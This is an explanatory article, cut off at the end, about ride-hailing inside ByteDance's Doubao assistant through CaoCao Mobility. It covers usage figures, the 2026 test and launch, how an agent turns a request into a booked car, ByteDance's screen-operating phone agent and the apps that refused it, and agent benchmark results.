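# Ride-hailing inside ByteDance's Doubao assistant

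## What are Doubao and CaoCao, and how does ride-hailing work in China?

Doubao is an AI assistant app from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In June 2026 ByteDance began letting some Doubao users in Beijing and Hangzhou order a ride in the app by typing or saying where they wanted to go. The cars and drivers come from CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company backed by the carmaker Geely. In September CaoCao announced the service for Beijing, Hangzhou and Suzhou, according to Yicai's *China's CaoCao Launches AI Ride-Hailing Service With ByteDance's Doubao* (2026).

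### Doubao

People use Doubao to answer questions, draft text, and make images and video. The basic service is free. ByteDance launched it in August 2023, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*. DoNews' *豆包灰测打车背后* (2026), a business column on the ride-hailing test, gives 2024 as the year Doubao debuted as a separate app, but it mentions the date only loosely in looking back, so the more exact 2023 date is safer.

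Doubao is also the name of a family of language models. The Doubao model handles language inside the app, and ByteDance sells it to other companies through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Carmakers have put it into more than seven million cars, according to Volcano Engine figures reported by DoNews. Volcano Engine's president said in June 2026 that the model was handling over 180 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day, but that total includes other companies' traffic, so it doesn't show how many people use the app.

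Two figures for the Doubao app circulated when the ride-hailing test began. It reportedp had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and daily users peaked at 145 million around the Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday. DoNews printed both figures without a source. The monthly figure probably comes from QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm that measures app use, because it falls between QuestMobile's counts of 157 million in August 2025, as Chow reported, and 382 million in May 2026, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026).

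The daily peak is harder to trace. An NPR report, Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), gives nearly the same number, more than 144 million, and attributes it to promotions ByteDance ran with state television during the New Year gala, one of the most watched broadcasts in the country. Daily use fell back after the holiday. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) gives a better idea of an ordinary day just before the holiday season. It cites people familiar with ByteDance's internal data, who put Doubao at just over 100 million daily users that December.

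QuestMobile's latest count is higher again, at 419 million Doubao users in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). Some of the rise since May may come from a change in how users are counted. The May figure is the app's monthly active users, while the September figure is a "deduplicated" total. When QuestMobile applies that label to whole companies, it includes people who arrive through mini-programs, small apps that run inside a larger one. The effect may be slight, because ByteDance's video app Douyin has 1.029 billion users both in the September report and in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of the year, which 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) covered. Doubao was certainly still growing, since QuestMobile reported that it added nearly 14 million users in June alone.

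Doubao was far ahead of the other Chinese AI apps in the May count. Qwen, from the e-commerce company Alibaba, had 167 million monthly users, and DeepSeek had 130 million. Doubao ranked only sixteenth among all Chinese apps.

In September, the average user opened Doubao 72 times and spent a total of 132.5 minutes in it, or less than two minutes per visit. Both numbers had fallen since the previous quarter, visits by 6.1% and minutes by 7.8%, while DeepSeek's rose.

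Much of Doubao's reach depends on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which also sells goods and local deals. Michigan Public described Doubao as appearing inside Douyin as a contact users can message. Traffic from Douyin and from Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, also let Doubao grow cheaply. ByteDance insiders told TechNode that no other company product had reached 100 million daily users on such a small marketing budget. By May 2026, 330 million people used both Doubao and Douyin, according to QuestMobile figures in DoNews. If QuestMobile counted both figures on the same basis, roughly six in seven of Doubao's 382 million monthly users that month also used Douyin.

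ByteDance had also begun to let people buy things in Doubao before it added ride-hailing. In March 2026 it was testing a checkout that let some users order and pay for goods without leaving Doubao for Douyin's shop. In May it added Douyin's group-buying deals, which are prepaid discount vouchers that customers redeem at restaurants and other local businesses. Users could pay for a voucher, look up the order and see the redemption code in Doubao. Douyin already ran both of these businesses, but ByteDance used an outside company for cars and drivers.

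### CaoCao Mobility

Geely set up CaoCao on 21 May 2015 as a strategic investment in shared electric cars, according to 杨 (2026) in *曹操出行宣布全面 AI 转型，到 2030 年累计部署 10 万辆 Robotaxi*. CaoCao is headquartered in Suzhou, and its operating company is registered in Hangzhou. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 25 June 2025, almost exactly a year before the Doubao test.

CaoCao's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) is the best source on the company's size. The accounts are unaudited, but they are more reliable than most of the numbers about Doubao because a listed company is accountable to its exchange for what it publishes. At the end of June, CaoCao operated in 215 cities, 20 of them new since January. Over the half-year, it averaged 758,000 active drivers a month, up 36.8% from a year earlier, and 44.6 million active users a month, up 17.1%. Revenue was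 10.3 billion yuan, about 95% of it from carrying passengers. The company lost 380 million yuan, compared with 460 million a year earlier.

Many of CaoCao's 758,000 active drivers presumably drive for it only occasionally or also drive for other companies. CaoCao's transactions in the half-year totaled 12.4 billion yuan. If all of that came from rides, each active driver brought in about 2,700 yuan a month in fares, before any deductions.

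Geely's influence shows in CaoCao's fleet, which includes what CaoCao calls purpose-built vehicles, models designed for ride-hailing. CaoCao also sells cars to fleet operators and individual drivers. It is preparing for robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, but had only 140 in testing and operation at the end of June, compared with hundreds of thousands of human drivers.

Passengers can book CaoCao cars through other companies' apps as well as CaoCao's own platform. According to a footnote in its results, CaoCao removes duplicates from its user count only within its own platform, because the other apps do not pass on detailed personal information. Someone who books a CaoCao car through two different apps may therefore count as two users.

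### The app, the platform and the driver

A ride order in China involves three roles: the app where the passenger requests a car; the ride-hailing platform, the company that takes the order, picks a driver and sends the car; and the driver who makes the trip. Of these, only the platform needs a licence as a ride-hailing company. The transport ministry's (交通运输部) basic rules for the trade, *网络预约出租汽车经营服务管理暂行办法* (2016), define the platform as a company that builds an online service to match supply with demand and provides pre-booked taxi rides with vehicles and drivers that meet the official conditions.

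Often one company fills the first two roles. Didi, the largest company in the business, for example, runs the app the passenger opens and also finds the driver. It averaged 40.1 million orders a day in China in the second quarter of 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese Ride-Hailing Giant Didi Averages 15 Million Daily Bookings in Second Quarter*.

Different companies can also fill these roles. Amap, Alibaba's map app, had 913 million monthly users in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, the fifth-largest audience of any app in China. A passenger who looks up a route there can order a car on the same screen and choose among offers from several ride-hailing platforms. Amap passes the order to the chosen platform, which dispatches one of its own drivers, and Amap takes a share of the fare as commission. An app that works this way is called an aggregator. Aggregators are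 useful to smaller platforms because few people keep a separate app for every taxi company, and CaoCao relies heavily on them for passengers.

Users book rides through ByteDance's Doubao app, and CaoCao provides them. Doubao's role is roughly the same as that of Amap, an aggregator, but aggregators offer a choice of platforms and Doubao began with only one.

The transport ministry publishes monthly figures for the whole market, drawn from a monitoring system to which the companies send their order data. 交通运输部's *网络预约出租汽车监管信息交互平台运行管理办法* (2022), which sets the rules for running that system, requires aggregators as well as platforms to supply data. 东方财富网's *网约车监管信息交互系统10月份共收到订单信息10.29亿单* (2026) reported that China had 402 licensed ride-hailing platforms at the end of October 2026 and that the system recorded 1.029 billion orders that month, which is about 33 million a day.

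In September, the latest month with figures, aggregators handled 324 million of 981 million ride-hailing orders, according to the ministry release reported in 王 (2026), *网约车监管信息交互系统9月份共收到订单信息9.81亿单*. About one ride in three therefore began in an app that did not dispatch the car. The share seems to be rising slightly. In November 2025 aggregators handled 277 million of 904 million orders, a little under 31%, according to the ministry figures in Jiemian's *China logs 904 million ride-hailing orders in November*.

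Dividing Didi's orders by the ministry's total doesn't give its market share, because Didi alone reported more orders a day than the ministry's system received from all platforms. The two totals evidently measure different things; Didi's probably includes services, such as ordinary taxis and carpools, that fall outside the ministry's category. CaoCao's rank in the market is also hard to determine. The ministry includes it among the ten platforms with the most orders, but ranks those ten by how well they comply with licensing rules and gives no order count for any of them.

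Compliance here means the share of orders in which both the driver and the car hold the required permits. CaoCao ranked sixth of the ten on this measure in September, ahead of Didi. The ministry also ranks 36 major cities. Of the first two cities in the Doubao test, Hangzhou ranks third and Beijing last.

Didi appears in the September release as both a platform and an aggregator, because its app also passes some orders to other licensed companies. The aggregator list also includes Amap, the search company Baidu, the travel agency Ctrip, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan, but not Doubao. As the list shows, people in China could already order a car in many apps used mainly for something else, such as maps, search or takeaway food. The new feature ByteDance added in June was ordering one through conversation with an assistant.

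### What a limited test is

In June, ByteDance released the function as a limited test, opening it to a selected share of users before any general launch. The Chinese term is *huidu ceshi*, "grey test", where grey is the stage between off and on. English-language reports usually call it a beta, which can suggest that people sign up, but in a limited test the company chooses the accounts, by city, by type of phone or at random. Everyone else sees the app unchanged. One person might therefore have been able to order a car in Doubao while another in the same city, with the same version of the app, could not.

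App companies release new functions in stages mainly to limit the damage from mistakes. If a function fails, the failure affects thousands of people instead of hundreds of millions, and the company can switch the function off without withdrawing the whole app. A staged release also lets engineers see how much traffic their servers must carry, and lets managers compare users who have the function with similar users who don't. Ride-hailing requires more caution because a misunderstood address can send a driver to the wrong street, while users can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. The partner also needs enough cars nearby to meet the demand the app creates.

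ByteDance had already used the method for Doubao's shopping checkout in March. CaoCao described the June release to its shareholders as a "limited pilot release". Neither company has published how many people the pilot included.

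## What was released in June 2026, and what has happened since?

The press first reported Doubao's ride-hailing test on 22 June 2026, and CaoCao announced a wider launch on 9 September. Public information about these events comes mainly from CaoCao's statements, a reporter who had access on the day the news broke, and an unnamed person who spoke to the business news outlet Yicai. No statement by ByteDance about the ride service has come to light.

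### The agreement of 18 June

ByteDance had already added ride-hailing to Douyin in January 2025, with Amap as the only provider, according to TechNode's *Douyin launches ride hailing service partners with Gaode Maps* (2025). Users had to open Douyin's wallet to find the option. Amap managed the rides and offered fewer choices there than in its own app, leaving out carpooling, for example. For Doubao, ByteDance chose CaoCao, a ride-hailing platform, instead of an aggregator like Amap.

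CaoCao made the partnership public on 18 June at a car-industry expo in Hong Kong. In a press release, CaoCao Mobility (2026) said it had signed a framework agreement that day with Douyin Group, the ByteDance company that runs Douyin. Framework agreements usually set out what the companies intend to do together and leave the details to later contracts. This one covered access to ride services through AI, and music recommendations in cars. CaoCao gave no launch date, cities or financial terms, and did not mention Doubao by name. Most of the release was about its plans for robotaxis and self-driving vans.

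The next day, 天天值得买's *牵手集团，升级RoboX战略，曹操出行构建AI时代最大的物理AI服务网络* (2026), a self-published column on the Chinese web portal Sina, clarified Doubao's part. Citing information from the expo, the columnist wrote that a small test of ride-hailing in Doubao had already begun. Users would type a request and confirm the order with one tap, as reporters also found three days later.

The column is openly promotional. The writer compares CaoCao with Amazon and repeats an unnamed insider's promise that Doubao would have full access to CaoCao's services before the end of 2026. That forecast deserves little weight. The column is more credible on the timing of the test, because it appeared before the feature was widely known and got the basic design right. The writer called the test *neice*, "internal test", so the first users may have been employees or invited guests.

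The public learned of the feature on 22 June. The test may have started several days earlier, but probably not much earlier than that. Yicai's *AI可以打车了，它是网约车的新入口还是新噱头？* (陆, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in June to work together and ran the test afterwards.

### The first reports

The news spread on Monday 22 June. The earliest report with a known time is DoNews' *豆包App上线灰测打车服务，接入曹操出行* (2026), a short item published at 11:34 that morning. DoNews named no source and noted that an AI model had generated the text. 凤凰网科技 published *豆包App灰测打车功能，由曹操出行提供服务* (2026) five minutes later, with much the same information. It credited a Chinese outlet called 读佳 (Dujia) and described the test as part of CaoCao's partnership with Doubao.

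The best evidence from that day is an article by the technology outlet Zhidongxi, which 凤凰网 carried at 12:48. Zhidongxi's reporter in Beijing, who had access to the test, asked Doubao for a car to Wudaokou, a neighbourhood in the north-west of the city, and ordered one from CaoCao without leaving the chat. The feature therefore worked for at least one user, but the trial doesn't establish how many people had access, and it covered only Beijing. The first reports about Hangzhou relied on 读佳.

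Zhidongxi's reporter wrote that the service had gone live "quietly", but at 15:35 the financial news site Wallstreetcn published *曹操出行接入豆包打车灰测 AI助手正探索更多场景*, in which 王 wrote that Doubao had "officially" started the test. "Officially" suggests that ByteDance had announced it, but 王 quoted no announcement and named no source. 王 also thought that ByteDance was using real orders to check how accurately the model matched users' words to places on the map. That would be a sensible use of a limited test, but 王 cited no source for this either.

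By the afternoon the test had become a topic on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. TechWeb's *豆包APP灰测打车功能 由曹操出行提供服务* (2026), published at 16:08, drew on users' posts and on 读佳. It said the topic had shot up onto Weibo's hot-search list, which shows about fifty topics at a time, but did not give its position. The next day TechNode, with TechWeb as its only source, wrote that the topic had "climbed to the top of Weibo's trending list". The topic may have reached first place, but TechWeb's wording supports only that it made the list.

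The story was less well supported than the number of articles on 22 June suggests. Apart from users' posts, most of the coverage probably goes back to 读佳's report and Zhidongxi's trial. Longer pieces later that week added little about the extent of the test. On 24 June, 网上车市's *豆包能叫车了，AI打车大战正式开打* (2026) called CaoCao the exclusive supplier. The DoNews column of 25 June still described the function as open only to some users in Beijing and Hangzhou.

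### What CaoCao told investors

CaoCao confirmed the test two months later, in the interim results it filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange on 27 August. The filing is the firmest evidence that the test took place, but it mentions the test in only one sentence and gives no cities or order numbers for it. CaoCao called itself "one of" Doubao's first partners in the mobility industry, whereas 天天值得买's columnist had called it the first.

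These accounts don't show how much business Doubao brought in. They end on 30 June, when the test had been public for eight days.

In a press release the day after the filing, CaoCao (2026) went slightly further and said it had "jointly developed" the service with Doubao. It did not explain how the companies divided the work, and there is no account from ByteDance.

There is no known separate exchange filing about the June agreement. Companies listed in Hong Kong must promptly disclose information that is likely to move their share price significantly. If CaoCao filed nothing, it presumably did not consider the agreement financially important enough to require a filing.

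### The September launch

CaoCao announced the launch on the morning of 9 September. It said Beijing, Hangzhou and Suzhou were the first cities and that it would gradually add more (陈, 2026, *曹操出行携手豆包推出AI打车，北京、杭州、苏州首批上线*, *Beijing News*). It did not name the other cities or give dates.

The announcement included functions missing from the June reports. Doubao could now suggest a ride unprompted when a user asked about a route, a restaurant or somewhere to go out, according to IT之家's *曹操出行与豆包联合推出AI打车服务* (2026). IT之家 also said users could choose car settings such as temperature and music in the chat. These settings may not all have been ready, because 陈 reported that CaoCao still planned to expand functions including car controls.

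CaoCao was also testing accessible cars through Doubao in parts of Suzhou and Hangzhou. Doubao would recommend one if a user mentioned a wheelchair or difficulty moving around. The trial probably left out Beijing because of where CaoCao's accessible cars were. According to its interim results, the company had just over 1,000 of them in nearly 20 large cities at the end of June, and the ten cities it named included Hangzhou and Suzhou but not Beijing.

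It is unclear whether the September launch ended the limited test. CaoCao used the ordinary Chinese term for putting a service online, and 陆 wrote simply that users could order a car in the Doubao app. Both suggest that anyone with Doubao in the three cities could now use the function. But neither CaoCao nor the reporters said so explicitly, and ByteDance could still have been limiting access to selected accounts.

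#### Why these cities

The test locations seem to have been chosen for convenience. A person familiar with the matter told 陆 that testing was easier because the two companies are based in Beijing and Hangzhou. Presumably, employees could try the service on their own trips, and CaoCao's managers could deal with drivers directly when something went wrong.

Yicai's English version, published the next day, applied this explanation to all three cities. ByteDance is based in Beijing, while CaoCao has its headquarters in Suzhou and its operating company is registered in Hangzhou. In the Chinese article, Lu (陆) had given the reason only for Beijing and Hangzhou, the cities in the June test. Yicai's editors may have added Suzhou, though the reason fits it equally well.

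The explanation comes from one unnamed person but is plausible. The companies do not seem to have picked cities for their record on permits, for instance, since Hangzhou is near the top of the transport ministry's ranking and Beijing is at the bottom.

#### One supplier

陆 reported that CaoCao was still the only ride-hailing platform connected to Doubao in September. 网上车市 had called it the exclusive supplier in June, but no exclusivity clause has come to light, and ByteDance may just have started with one partner. CaoCao does not appear to have committed to working only with Doubao either, since the person who spoke to 陆 said the company might connect its service to other AI agents and to phone assistants.

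### Since September

The service covered three cities and used one ride-hailing platform, according to the latest known reports of its extent, from 9 and 10 September. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a fourth city, a second platform, order figures or a withdrawal of the service. This lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the June test reached users before any known announcement by ByteDance, and the company could add a city or platform just as quietly.

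If the service stayed in three cities, it covered a small part of CaoCao's 215-city network. The insider in 天天值得买's column had promised full access within 2026. That could mean every type of CaoCao ride rather than every city, but there was no sign of either with less than four weeks of the year left. CaoCao itself had committed only to gradual expansion.

CaoCao's annual results should be the next official source of figures. Hong Kong's listing rules require the company to publish them by the end of March 2027. They may not show how many orders came through Doubao, since CaoCao's interim results gave only a single total for the commissions it paid to all aggregators.

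## How does a typed request become a booked car?

To book a car in Doubao, a user types or says where to go, lets the app read the phone's location, chooses a type of car and taps a button. CaoCao then finds a driver. Reporters have described most of what users see. ByteDance does not seem to have published how the feature works internally, so any account of that is inferred from how language models generally use outside services.

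### From a sentence to two points on a map

A language model only produces text, so it cannot look up a fare or send a car itself. Developers therefore give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the information needed to run it. When a request requires a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the necessary details in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then answers the user or calls another tool. Some tools work only after others have run. For example, *VitaBench* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a test for agents in which the model has to look up an order before it can change it.

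Doubao presumably books rides mainly through CaoCao's API, an interface that lets other companies' software get prices and place orders. 王 reported in June that Doubao matched requests with CaoCao's cars this way. 王 gave no source, but the arrangement is common and would explain why users didn't have to open CaoCao's app.

The most detailed account of a booking is Zhidongxi's trial in Beijing on 22 June. The reporter typed "take a taxi to Wudaokou", using the Chinese verb *dache*, which also covers ride-hailing cars. Doubao started CaoCao's service and opened a page asking for permission to use the reporter's location.

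By this point the model had presumably recognised the request as an order for a car, rather than a question about how to reach Wudaokou, and identified the destination. The request gave no starting point, so the app needed the phone's location. Zhidongxi did not say whether the location permission covered Doubao alone or CaoCao too, but CaoCao needs the pickup point either way to send a driver.

Once the reporter agreed, the app set the pickup point to the reporter's current position and changed the destination from "Wudaokou" to "Wudaokou metro station, exit B (south)". Wudaokou is a whole neighbourhood, and a driver needs an exact place to stop. A language model may give the neighbourhood's rough location, but it is an unreliable source of exact coordinates. Software therefore normally sends the place name to a map service, which returns a list of matches. The software then picks one or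 asks the user to choose.

A metro exit is a sensible default because most people can find it, but it is the wrong place for someone meeting friends at a restaurant at the other end of the neighbourhood. Zhidongxi's article doesn't mention any question from Doubao about which part of Wudaokou the reporter meant.

It is also unclear whose map supplied the exit. Chen Liteng, an analyst at the e-commerce research firm 网经社, told 陆 that Doubao's weaknesses included not having its own mapping. CaoCao may therefore run the place search as part of its API, or ByteDance may use an outside map company. If CaoCao runs it, a vague place name should lead to the same spot in Doubao as in CaoCao's own app, but if another company does, the two apps could send a driver to different sides of the same station.

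### Prices, confirmation and dispatch

Once both points were set, Doubao offered the reporter several types of CaoCao car, including a discounted class for longer trips, a budget class, a "Smart White Car" and a premium car. It recommended the discounted class, at an estimated 17.6 yuan for a trip of 7.2 km and 19 minutes.

These figures presumably came from CaoCao, which runs the cars and sets the fares. An app would normally copy such numbers from the API's reply into a fixed layout, because a language model could get one wrong when writing them out. The price may differ from the one CaoCao shows its own users, since 网上车市 reported that the same trip cost a few yuan more in Doubao.

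The reporter then tapped "confirm ride", and Doubao placed the order. A mistake by the model before that tap wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, because a driver sets out only after it. Developers commonly have the button send the order directly, without involving the model again. No report confirms that ByteDance did so, but the fixed button suggests it.

CaoCao takes over at this point and chooses the driver. Drivers get a small bonus for Doubao orders, according to 凤凰网科技, so CaoCao can evidently identify which orders come from Doubao. 王 noted that at rush hour or in extreme weather, the service still depends on whether there are empty cars nearby.

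After the order, the chat showed the car's live position, the driver's details, and the estimated price, distance and arrival time. The reporter could contact the driver or cancel. CaoCao must be sending the position, since it tracks its drivers through their phones. Doubao can redraw the map without using the language model.

Zhidongxi's article stops before the ride and does not describe payment. In September, 陆 reported that users also paid in the Doubao app. ByteDance may have reused the checkout it had already built for goods and vouchers. The fare quoted in June was an estimate, so the final charge probably comes after the trip, as is usual in ride-hailing. Chen thought Doubao had not integrated payment and membership schemes well enough, but the article doesn't explain what was missing.

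### Why "no taxis" worked and "a woman driver" did not

Zhidongxi's reporter also tried a harder request, giving the full address of a cultural venue on Yiheyuan Road in north-west Beijing and asking for a woman driver and no taxis. Doubao listed only ride-hailing cars. It could not filter drivers by sex, but it could add the preference to the order as a note so that CaoCao would try to meet it.

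Doubao understood both wishes, so the difference probably lies in what CaoCao's API allows. Taxis are one of the types of car on offer. If the API labels each offer with its type, Doubao can leave out the taxis before the user orders, without CaoCao's help.

A request for a woman driver is harder to meet because CaoCao assigns the driver only after the user has seen the prices and confirmed. To guarantee a woman, Doubao would have to send that requirement with the order, in a field that CaoCao's dispatch software enforces. The API apparently had no such field in June. CaoCao hasn't explained the omission, but it may have wanted, for example, to avoid longer waits when few women were driving nearby.

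A note asking for a woman driver is much weaker than a filter. Zhidongxi took the note as a request to the platform but did not report whether a woman came. If CaoCao's dispatch software ignores notes and only shows them to the driver, the driver sees the request after CaoCao has already assigned the trip. A passenger who wants a woman driver for safety would need to know before confirming that the note may not affect who is assigned. 网上车市 described the same limit two days later, using the same two requests, so it was probably repeating Zhidongxi's trial.

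Many other requests would run into the same problem. A user can ask for a quiet driver or a car that doesn't smell of smoke, and the model will interpret the request correctly. But unless CaoCao records these details and lets Doubao filter by them, Doubao can at most pass on a message.

### What CaoCao added in September

In September, CaoCao announced more ways to start a booking and more rider preferences that a booking could meet. These details come from CaoCao, and no reporter is known to have tested the new functions.

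When Doubao offers a ride unprompted, it takes the destination from the conversation, such as a restaurant the user asked about, so the user doesn't have to type it again. Software can look up the location, request prices for a trip from the user's current position, and show the result as an option. Doubao has to predict when an offer will be welcome, since many people who ask about a restaurant are only curious or plan to go next week. According to IT之家, the app offers travel plans for the user to choose from, so the user still decides whether to order.

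CaoCao also linked certain preferences to types of car. Gasgoo's *Cao Cao Mobility Launches AI Ride-Hailing Service with Doubao* (2026) gives as examples extra legroom and "pre-ventilation" (airing out the car before the passenger gets in). A user who mentions either may see a premium car or a Smart White Car. As with "no taxis", CaoCao can meet these preferences because it has a matching category of car.

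The accessible cars on trial in parts of Suzhou and Hangzhou work on the same principle. Gasgoo wrote that the system recognises terms such as "wheelchair" in order to "dispatch" an accessible vehicle, while IT之家, which drew on the companies' announcement, wrote that it recommends one. "Recommends" fits better with a service in which users confirm every order. With automatic dispatch, someone who asks about wheelchairs on behalf of a relative and then orders a car for themselves could get an accessible car they do not need. Failing to offer an accessible car to a passenger who uses a wheelchair would be worse, because they could end up with a car they cannot get into.

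The in-car settings are more complicated because Doubao must pass them to CaoCao, which must then pass them to the car it has assigned. Users can choose the temperature, music, route and type of ventilation, and Gasgoo reported that the car adjusts before it arrives. This depends on CaoCao's custom-built vehicles, which its software can control remotely, whereas the driver of an ordinary car would have to change the settings by hand.

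According to Gasgoo, the system also remembers frequent habits and applies them to later rides. It could save them as settings in the user's CaoCao account, or the Doubao model could infer them from past conversations. Inference can detect more habits than a simple, predictable list of settings, but it can also treat a single request as a lasting preference. CaoCao hasn't said which method the service uses, or which company keeps the information.

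### Ordering through an API or through the screen

ByteDance has also tried ordering rides through an agent that operates other companies' apps on the phone's screen. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the buttons, simulates a tap, and takes another screenshot to check the result. It repeats this until the task is done. Engineers call this a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface, the buttons and menus that people normally use.

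With an API, the supplier decides in advance what the assistant may do. In *阿宝、小微和豆包*, a comparison of Chinese phone agents, 张 (2026) writes that the connection defines what the assistant can call, what comes back, and which steps need confirmation. A GUI agent needs no such connection. It can try any app on the phone, including those whose makers have never dealt with ByteDance, and can in principle reach every function a person can.

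The drawback of using a GUI agent is that it must complete many small steps to order a car. Suppose it has to make 15 taps and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole order about 74% of the time (0.98^15). Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so this figure is only illustrative. Pop-up ads and redesigned menus can also cause errors, whereas an API request doesn't depend on the app's appearance.

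A GUI agent might not have found a woman driver either, because it could not select that option if CaoCao's own app doesn't offer it.

#### The first phone, December 2025

ByteDance tried the screen method in the Doubao phone assistant, a version of Doubao built into a phone's system software. The first phone with it, ZTE's Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan, according to *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026). A user could ask for a milk tea, and the agent would search a delivery app, choose a shop and fill in the order, leaving the payment to the user.

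The agent ran into problems with other apps almost at once. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that users who had the agent operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, were logged out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. It also listed Agricultural Bank of China's app among those said to block the assistant. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have been the cause. That is plausible, since many fraudsters and spammers also use automated tapping. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat function on 3 December, and two days later it restricted the agent's use in financial apps, some games and schemes that pay users for activity.

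The agent could still order cars on the M153 for months afterwards. 闫 (2026) reported in *豆包手机，先踩了一脚刹车*, an article in the magazine *China Entrepreneur*, that some owners lost this function on 14 September 2026. This time ByteDance itself had stopped it. Several owners complained that they had got used to having the AI hail taxis and order takeaways, and no longer liked doing it by hand.

#### The second phone and the apps that refused

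ByteDance paused the function because it was releasing a consumer version of the phone assistant, with new rules for other companies' apps. The rules, called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, let developers decide whether the agent can operate their apps. According to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), developers can also ban particular actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. For the first 30 days, the agent would operate only the phone's built-in apps, ByteDance's apps, and others whose developers had agreed.

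The restriction was obvious on the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. 郑 (2026) tested its agent for *National Business Daily* on 16 September, the day the phone went on sale. *“豆包手机二代”落地* reports that the agent couldn't post, shop or order takeaway in any of the apps 郑 tried, including WeChat, Meituan and Taobao.

When the 30 days ended on 14 October, ByteDance said it would gradually open up apps whose developers had not refused. By then 151 apps had refused, according to *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026). Tencent and companies linked to it accounted for 65 of them, and Alibaba's group for 23. People can still use these apps on the phone by hand. 吕 suggests reasons for refusing that include privacy, payment security and competition, since an app loses some control over its customers when another company's assistant operates it.

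For rides, the most important refusal is Amap's, because an agent that could operate Amap would have had a far wider choice of cars than Doubao has with its single supplier. 符, who counted 155 refusals, lists Amap among the Alibaba apps. Whether an app's refusal should override its user's wishes is legally disputed.

CaoCao became the first ride service connected to Doubao's phone assistant on 14 September, the day the consumer version came out, according to 潇湘晨报's *曹操出行首批接入豆包手机助手，率先布局“AI+端侧”生态* (2026). The article reads like a company announcement and relies partly on a promotional video. In the video, a user presses a button on the side of the phone or speaks to the assistant, which reads a place name from the screen and offers a ride there. The user doesn't have to open CaoCao's app.

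This seems to combine the two methods. The assistant reads the destination from the screen, then orders through CaoCao's service, presumably over an API as in the Doubao app. It could still misread a place name, but it no longer has to tap through an app whose owner might block it.

### How often do agents get such tasks wrong?

Neither company has published an error rate for rides in Doubao. The closest public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The delivery company Meituan has produced two that cover local services and travel. They don't include ride-hailing, but both test Doubao models.

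For the first, He and colleagues built a simulated world with 66 tools for ordering deliveries, using restaurants and shops, and booking hotels, attractions, trains and flights. A language model plays the customer and gives the customer's requirements gradually. Of the 400 tasks, 100 combine several kinds of service. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, and each agent tries each task four times.

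OpenAI's o3, the best model in September 2025, passed 30.0% of attempts at the combined tasks and 48.3% at the single-service tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking passed 17.0% of the combined tasks and between 18.0% (travel) and 43.3% (restaurants and shops) of the single-service tasks.

Consistency was a separate weakness. o3 completed 61% of the combined tasks at least once in four tries, but only 6% in all four. A user who gets the right booking once therefore can't assume that the same request will work again.

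These scores probably overstate the risk in a simple ride. He and colleagues counted how many separate points an agent had to reason about in each kind of task. Restaurant and shop tasks averaged 5.6 points, and the models passed 42.1% of the tasks. Combined tasks averaged 10.3 points, and the models passed 16.2%. "Take a taxi to Wudaokou" has perhaps two points, the destination and the fact that the user wants to leave now, and it needs only a few tools. Zhidongxi's second request, with an address and two conditions, was a little closer to the benchmark. A request to collect a friend on the way to the airport before a certain flight would be closer still.

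Most of the errors were of a kind that could affect rides. The researchers sorted 76 failures by Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and attributed 61.8% to faulty reasoning, including reasoning about space and time, and 21.1% to incorrect tool use. When a tool failed, agents often repeated the same attempt instead of trying something else.

The second benchmark, *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is more directly relevant to the September functions. It has 56 fictional users with more than 2,000 preferences in total, some of which change over time. The agent must work out what each user wants and act on it, using evidence scattered through past conversations and records of orders and searches.

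Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.503 out of 1. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro came second with 0.474. Both could reread the user's whole history, which becomes slow and expensive as the history grows. The Doubao model's score fell to 0.428 when it had to keep its own notes instead, and to 0.339 when software searched the history for records similar to the new request.

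ByteDance's models averaged only 49.3% even when Chen and colleagues gave the agents a correct list of the relevant preferences, so perfect memory alone would not have solved the problem. The models often chose popular or highly rated options over what the user liked. This suggests that CaoCao's remembered habits are better stored as a plain list that software applies automatically. Software can apply a saved temperature of 22 degrees without interpreting it, unlike a preference such as "she usually prefers the cheaper car unless it's raining".

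The agents did worst when they had to notice missing information and ask for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on ordinary ones, and the gap was similar for DeepSeek's models. Agents tended to proceed with the information they had instead of asking. In a ride app, that would mean choosing one of two hotels with the same name, or one exit of a large station, without checking.

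Newer models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, and ByteDance has not said which version of the Doubao model handles rides. Unlike in the benchmarks, the user also sees the route, car and price before confirming. They should notice a destination in the wrong district, because the distance and fare would look wrong. They are less likely to notice a pickup point on the wrong side of a wide road until the car stops there, because the price would look normal.

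## What does a ride cost the passenger and pay the driver?

In the only price comparison with published figures, a ride cost about a third more in Doubao than in CaoCao's own app. CaoCao's drivers reportedly received an extra 2 yuan for each Doubao order. Both press reports date from the June test, and neither company has commented on them.

### The June price comparison

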